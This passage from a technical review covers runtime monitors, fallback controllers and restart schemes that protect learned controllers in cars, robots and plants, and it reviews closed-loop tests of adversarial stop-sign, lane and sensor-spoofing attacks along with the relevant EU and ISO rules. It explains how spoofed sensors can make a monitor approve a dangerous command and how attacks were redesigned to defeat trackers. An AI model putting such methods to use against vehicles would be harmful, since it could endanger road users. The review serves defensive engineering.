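*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the drawbacks of filters and Simplex. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and their commands can chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids this optimisation but may intervene too early if engineers can verify only part of the region from which the machine can recover. Jäger and colleagues therefore give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and choose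 among them to suit the situation, which gives the learned controller more room to operate.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead blends the commands of the two controllers, using weights that change during operation. This avoids abrupt switches, but a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average command drives the vehicle into the tree.

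A network can also come to depend on its filter. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum while a filter replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one. When tested without the filter, these networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs. Networks penalized for such commands during training gave none.

### When the monitor sees the same false picture

Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the true state of the machine. If the monitor uses a spoofed sensor, it can approve a dangerous command even though its calculation is correct.

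Suppose one of the striped patterns from Bhupathiraju and colleagues makes a stereo camera overestimate the distance in the braking example by a constant 20 m. The monitor would brake when the camera reports 21.75 m, but the obstacle would be only 1.75 m away. The car covers 3 m during the delay, so it would hit the obstacle at full speed.

In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network steers by the same lidar distances that the monitor uses, so isolating the two on the chip does not prevent a lidar error from affecting both.

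### Perception Simplex: a second way to find obstacles

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In each, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. Their monitor therefore has its own obstacle detector, which contains no learned model and only checks whether something is in the way, without identifying it.

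The detector starts with the lowest of the lidar's stacked laser beams and calculates the slope between each measured point and the next. On level ground, the slope stays near zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector treats the point as part of an obstacle. Because the method is simple, engineers can calculate how tall an object must be for the detector to find it at a given distance.

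This detection distance determines how fast the car may drive. If D is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin, a the braking deceleration and L the delay, the highest safe speed is

v = √( (a·L)² + 2·a·D ) − a·L

With a = 6 m/s², L = 0.2 s and D = 21.75 m, this gives 15 m/s, as in the braking example. For the car in their simulator and an obstacle 0.75 m tall, Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. They assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but their slowest measured calculations add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

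The researchers tested the detector on recordings of real traffic from 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into several parts, and concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles.

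They then ran the complete system in a driving simulator and deleted obstacles from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, the system's worst outcomes were the same as those of a car that braked from the start of each run. Above the limit, the system had more collisions than that car.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a car that pulls out in front. It also assumes that the lidar works properly. Bansal and colleagues exclude false laser signals, and they estimate that dense fog can cut the lidar's range to a hundredth. It is unclear whether the detector would find Cao and colleagues' reshaped traffic cone, which misled learned camera and lidar detectors. It might, because the cone still reflects laser pulses and the detector does not have to recognise it.

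### Allowing for measurement errors

Engineers can also make the switching rule allow for sensor errors up to a set limit. In a test on real traffic, Bansal and colleagues allowed for the detector overestimating distances by up to 10 cm plus 5%. In the braking example, an obstacle 21.75 m away could then appear to be 22.94 m away, so the monitor should brake once the reading falls to 22.94 m.

This works well for ordinary measurement noise. It doesn't protect against an attacker who can add 20 m to the reading, because allowing for an error that large would force the car to drive very slowly. The designer has to keep such attacks from reaching the monitor, for example by having the monitor use a different kind of sensor from the learned controller.

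### False alarms and needless stops

A cautious monitor brakes when there is no danger. In ten simulated drives past an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex finished the route only once, although the learned controller alone finished it every time.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by letting the monitor use the learned model's lane detection. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car releases the accelerator instead of braking. With this change, it finished seven of the ten drives. In ten other drives, with an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, both monitors prevented every collision, while the learned controller alone crashed every time.

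Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to rely on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that such reliance is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. A failure of the learned obstacle detector alone then cannot cause a collision, but if lane detection also fails, the car is less safe than with Perception Simplex. This independence is doubtful under attack, because in their test one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. A single pattern on the road might therefore corrupt both.

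Their design can also alert the learned controller to the obstacle before the monitor brakes, so that the controller can plan a way around it. In a separate simulation, this let the car finish 29 of 39 drives.

Even a very low rate of false alarms matters when checks are frequent. If a monitor checks ten times per second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car will make a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce these stops but delay braking by 0.2 seconds. At 15 m/s, that delay would increase the car's stopping distance by 3 m, to 24.75 m.

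Attackers can also trigger false alarms, as Bhupathiraju and colleagues did in their driving test. If a false alarm stops a car in a motorway lane or on a level crossing, the car is in danger. A graded response, such as slowing down first and stopping only when the evidence is strong, limits the damage an attacker can do. Nesti and colleagues' rover slows down this way, but after a full stop it waits for a person to confirm that it may continue. An attacker could therefore keep it out of service by repeatedly making it stop.

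### When stopping is not safe

A drone's fallback controller must be able to fly to a landing place and land, so the recoverable region depends on battery charge as well as position and speed. If the nearest landing place is three minutes away, the monitor must switch to the fallback while the battery still has enough charge for three minutes of flight plus a reserve.

The artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues tested in simulation gives insulin to people with diabetes to keep their blood sugar between 4 and 11 mmol/L. It is a harder case because no command can remove excess insulin from the body. The fallback can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to predict the effect of each dose and intervene before the pump delivers it. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 retraining updates,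 it gave none.

### Checkpoints and restarts

A fallback keeps the machine safe, but the main controller still needs repair. If an attacker has taken over the controller's software, the usual remedy is to restart it from a clean copy. There is time to do this because physical inertia makes machinery slow to respond. A large tanker, for example, needs minutes to change direction. Mertoguno and colleagues put a controller's cycle at about 10 to 100 times shorter than the machinery's response time.

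A restarted controller also needs the machine's current state. It can load a checkpoint, a saved copy of working data such as the estimated position and speed. But saving checkpoints takes computing resources, and the data are soon out of date. At 15 m/s, a machine travels 30 m in two seconds, so the controller has to update the saved position with new measurements. A checkpoint saved after the attack began may also contain the attacker's changes.

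Mertoguno and colleagues therefore favour a delayed backup, which they describe as part of a family of methods called BFT++. Two controllers run differently compiled versions of the same program, so an input that hijacks one will probably crash the other. A third controller receives every input a few cycles later, through a queue. When one of the first two crashes, the system empties the queue before the harmful input reaches the third controller. The third then keeps the machine running and provides up-to-date data for restoring the others. This works if

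T_crash ≤ D · T_sc ≤ T_d − T_r

T_crash is the time between the attack and the crash, D is the number of places in the queue, and T_sc is the length of a cycle. T_d is again how long the machine can go without control, and T_r is the recovery time. With a cycle of 10 milliseconds and five places in the queue, the crash must happen within 50 milliseconds. A machine that tolerates 200 milliseconds without control and takes 100 milliseconds to recover also meets the second part of the condition. Mertoguno and colleagues report that BFT++ withstood a hacking competition sponsored by the US Navy.

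YOLO ("You Only Live Once") needs no extra controller. It restarts the existing one at regular intervals, much as rejuvenation reloads a model. Each restart clears the working memory, loads the program from read-only storage and varies the program so that the same attack is unlikely to work again. An attacker can therefore keep control for no longer than one interval, but the controller also loses its legitimate working data. According to Mertoguno and colleagues, demonstrations on an engine controller, a drone controller and a missile launcher showed that YOLO is practical.

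An attacker may try to keep a machine out of action by triggering one recovery after another. BFT++ counters this by filtering out inputs that have already caused a crash. Neither method corrects learned mistakes, and rejuvenation doesn't either.

### What Waymo and Mobileye describe

The self-driving technology developers Waymo and Mobileye have published descriptions of designs with independent checks. These explain how the systems are meant to work but are not evidence that they work that way.

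The *Waymo Safety Report* (2021) describes a second computer that runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main computer fails. The cars also have backup steering, braking and power. A separate collision-avoidance system monitors the road immediately ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system misses an object.

Mobileye has published a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which limit what the car's planning software may do. One rule sets the minimum distance to a car ahead that is also moving:

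d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If both cars drive at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.2 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 9.3 m. This is much less than the 21.75 m for a stationary obstacle, because the front car also travels some distance while stopping.

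The rule depends on correct measurements of speed and distance. To make measurement errors less likely, Mobileye describes two separate perception systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar. It also describes a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a guardian checks the output of the primary system and switches to the fallback if it finds an error. If the guardian approves a false output, the system does not switch to the fallback and the error is not corrected.

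## What evidence shows that a complete vehicle or plant is protected?

To find out whether a protected machine really behaves as its designers describe, somebody has to run it and watch.

Most tests of filters, voting schemes and detectors count wrong outputs on stored images. In such an open-loop test, the model's output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the machine, and its new position affects what its sensors record next. The two kinds of test can give different results. For example, a car that misses a stop sign in seven of ten images may still stop if it detects the sign in the other three at the right moment.

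### How rarely researchers test the whole system

*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on attacking and defending self-driving software. Only 25.4% of the work included a test on a complete driving system, either simulated or real. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In comparable research on drones, every attack study included such a test. One obstacle is that a suitable test car costs about $250,000. Three of the eight papers that proposed defences tested them against attacks designed to get around them.

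Defences have since become more common. The survey by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues includes 64 papers on autonomous systems from 2020 onwards, of which 32 concern defences and 17 concern attacks. But its scoring scheme rates defences on speed, adaptability, interpretability and use of resources, not on whether the vehicle stopped.

Shen and colleagues also tried three stop-sign attacks in a driving simulator, under 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. Two of them, including a version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, never made the car cross the stop line. The third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of pictures taken within 10 metres, yet it succeeded only at 10 mph. Detection results from the simulator and from 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign had an average correlation of 0.75, so the simulator is a reasonable but inexact guide.

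### Why a car can miss a sign and still stop

The tracker in driving software adds an object to its list after several successive detections and deletes it after several successive misses, so the software does not act on single pictures. Baidu Apollo's settings require four detections and six misses.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a simulated car still stops when altered stop signs fool its detector. They printed the signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 to 4 metres away, and recorded how often four detectors found them at each distance. The simulated car then received detections at those rates, while its tracker, planner and brakes worked normally. The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of three speeds. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of pictures,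 but the car never crossed the stop line.

One attack worked well from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of pictures. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. If the misses in that range were independent, the chance of six in a row would be less than one in a million. The tracker therefore still listed the sign when the car had to start braking.

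Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the stretch of road that decides the outcome, from where the detector first finds the sign to where braking must begin. They also gave more weight to small images of the sign, because an approaching camera records more of them. With the original attacks, the car had stopped in time in every case in this table:

| Attack and detector | Pictures with the sign hidden, original | Pictures with the sign hidden, redesigned | Violations, redesigned, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
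|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

A dash marks speeds that the researchers left out because the car did not reliably stop even for a normal sign. The average share of pictures in which the detector misses the sign is a poor measure of danger. Against YOLO v5, hiding the sign in another 21% of pictures turned a harmless attack into one that worked in every run at 35 mph.

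The original result also depended on how hard the car braked. When it braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², the unmodified attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With an existing attack on pedestrian detection, an unmodified T-shirt pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* describes tests of three published attacks on commercially available cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park. They had no access to the cars' software, so they calculated the patterns using public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars' own systems.

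The tests covered 30 combinations of sign, attack, public detector and car, with three runs each. The attack failed in every run for 28 combinations and succeeded in every run for the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Three of the four cars remembered signs. The researchers showed them a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and the cars still responded as if the sign were there. To estimate the effect, the researchers divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability x, its chance of success over the whole approach is

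x^m for hiding a real sign, and 1 − (1 − x)^m for making a false one appear.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the formulas give 3% and 97%. They treat the stretches as independent, but a pattern that fools the detector at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 15 metres too, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Memory cannot fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks, because the car without memory resisted every attack and the only car against which an attack succeeded had memory. The researchers tested only attacks that hide signs, not the kind that memory makes easier. The low speed also gave the cameras many more chances to detect each sign than they would have on a normal road.

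### Rules that overrule the model

Other parts of the driving software can also block an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested printed patterns against three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three. Patterns designed to steer it out of its lane fooled the learned models in two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed on course.

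TCP compares the model's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched this rule off, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed on course even without its GPS rule, probably because of how its low-level controller turns a path into steering commands. The GPS rule gave TCP a second source of evidence, which helped because the attacker could not falsify GPS. None of the three programs overruled a false command to stop. The tests covered one straight road and one turn.

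Other closed-loop results are less reassuring. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites road patches that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. *ReasonBreak* (2026) covers two newer driving models, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which produce both written reasoning and the car's path. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% and 48% of closed-loop tests, respectively.

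Closed-loop scores can also hide what kind of harm occurred. CARLA's driving score, which *AD²* (2026) uses to measure attacks, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without causing harm.

### Defences in closed-loop tests

Closed-loop tests of defences, as opposed to attacks, are still few, but several appeared in 2026. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects an object detector by randomly changing its weights. For each picture, a small network converts random numbers into slight weight changes, producing ten different detectors whose results the system combines. Even the strongest attacker in the study does not know the random numbers.

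Running ten detectors cuts the speed of a small on-board computer from 66.9 to 5.4 pictures per second. At that rate, a car going 35 mph travels almost 3 metres between pictures. AdROD therefore has a second mode that runs a single detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears, then switches on the others. Wu and colleagues report that this on-demand mode stays fast enough to control a car safely in front of traffic signs with adversarial patches. But an attack that hides the sign from the start could keep the other detectors off, because there would be no tracked object to disappear.

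*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) deals with cars that share their sensor data. An attacker who sends slightly false positions can make a stopped vehicle seem to be outside the lane. In four of ten simulated cases, the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. A detector called PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs.

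*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares ways of retraining two learned planners on dangerous traffic scenes. The table shows how often the simulated cars crashed in closed-loop tests:

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Dangerous scenes not aimed at a particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
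| Dangerous scenes written by fixed rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scenes aimed at the planner's own weaknesses | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on the scenes in the second row gave DiffusionDrive its best results in an open-loop test on recorded traffic, but in closed loop it crashed slightly more often than when trained without them. A developer who relied on the open-loop test would have chosen the wrong training data. The experiment covers only dangerous behaviour by other vehicles, so it does not show how the planners would cope with altered signs or false sensor data.

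For industrial plants, the closest equivalent is the emulated water-treatment plant of Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues, who counted an attack as successful only if it took the plant outside its safe limits. An operator can't easily repeat such attacks on a working plant, because a successful one could damage it.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

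p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good from about 30 trials upwards. For smaller tests, the exact formula shows how little a perfect result proves:

| Test | Result | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on one sign and one commercial car | 0 successes in 3 runs | 63% |
| One original stop-sign attack at one speed in Wang and colleagues' simulation | 0 violations in 10 runs | 26% |
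| PoseGuard | 0 missed attacks in 22 runs | 13% |

The researchers who tested the commercial cars argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed their results, partly because the car has many chances to detect the sign on each approach. This is plausible, but three runs are not enough to establish it. Many pictures of one sign taken on one afternoon are also not independent trials, because they share the same light, sign and camera.

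Road tests alone are not a practical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate this by driving, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for more than three years. Strictly speaking, the count restarts after every software update, because the new model may make different mistakes.

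Testing two redundant models separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together, but it relies on the assumption that their failures are independent, which is in doubt. A manufacturer can show that each model fails at most once in 1,000 inputs by running 3,000 trials on each without a failure. If the failures are independent, both models fail together at most once in a million inputs. Demonstrating that figure directly would take 3 million trials in which the two models never fail together.

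The bound also applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose one sticker design in a million makes a car miss a stop sign. A test of 10,000 random designs would find no failure 99% of the time. But an attacker could find the harmful design by following the model's gradient, then use it at every junction. Testers therefore need to try adaptive attacks on the complete system, as they do for ensembles, and even then a good result shows only that those attackers failed.

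### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers can achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act does not require redundancy. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained models and adversarial examples. The article sets no error rate or test, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

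Article 15 covers AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, which fall under their own approval laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

In the version adopted in 2024, these duties begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as water and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Operators can check the consolidated text to see which dates apply.

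UN Regulation No. 155 is the binding rule on attacks against cars and has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. Manufacturers must run an audited system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their countermeasures. The regulation does not prescribe how to test a neural network against adversarial examples.

### Voluntary standards and the problem of independence

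ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, is voluntary but widely used by manufacturers. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers may replace one part at level D with two redundant parts developed to level B, but only if the two are sufficiently independent.

To show that two parts are independent, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for anything that could make both fail together, such as a shared power supply, input or piece of software. Two identical copies generally do not qualify as independent. For three sign-reading networks, the analysis should reveal a shared camera, shared training pictures or a shared teacher model, but it does not measure how often the networks would misread the same sign. Different people wrote Knight and Leveson's programs, which still often failed together.

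ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to learned models in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Manufacturers who follow it build a documented argument that the model is safe enough, based on its data, training, architecture and monitoring in use. They must decide what evidence is sufficient.

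NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is also voluntary, and it describes the limits of defences more openly. NIST warns that most defences have only experimental support and no theoretical guarantee, and that greater robustness often reduces accuracy. It advises organisations to consider other ways of managing the risk in addition to adversarial testing. The taxonomy lists attacks for engineers to consider but sets no threshold for calling a system protected.

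Aviation has the most demanding targets. Under the official guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator asks developers to document and check the data, the training process and the finished model. This guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them.

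DO-178C, the standard aircraft makers normally follow for conventional software, covers programs written in several different versions. According to the standard, the protection provided by the differences usually cannot be measured. Developers therefore treat the extra versions as an addition to full verification, not a replacement for it.

None of these laws and standards contains a test that a manufacturer could use to show that learned models fail independently. The manufacturer can count how often the models fail on the same inputs, as Machida's coverage measure does, and repeat the count under attacks aimed at all of them. The resulting joint failure rate applies only to those inputs and attacks, and it can change with a new camera, a retrained model or a better attack.
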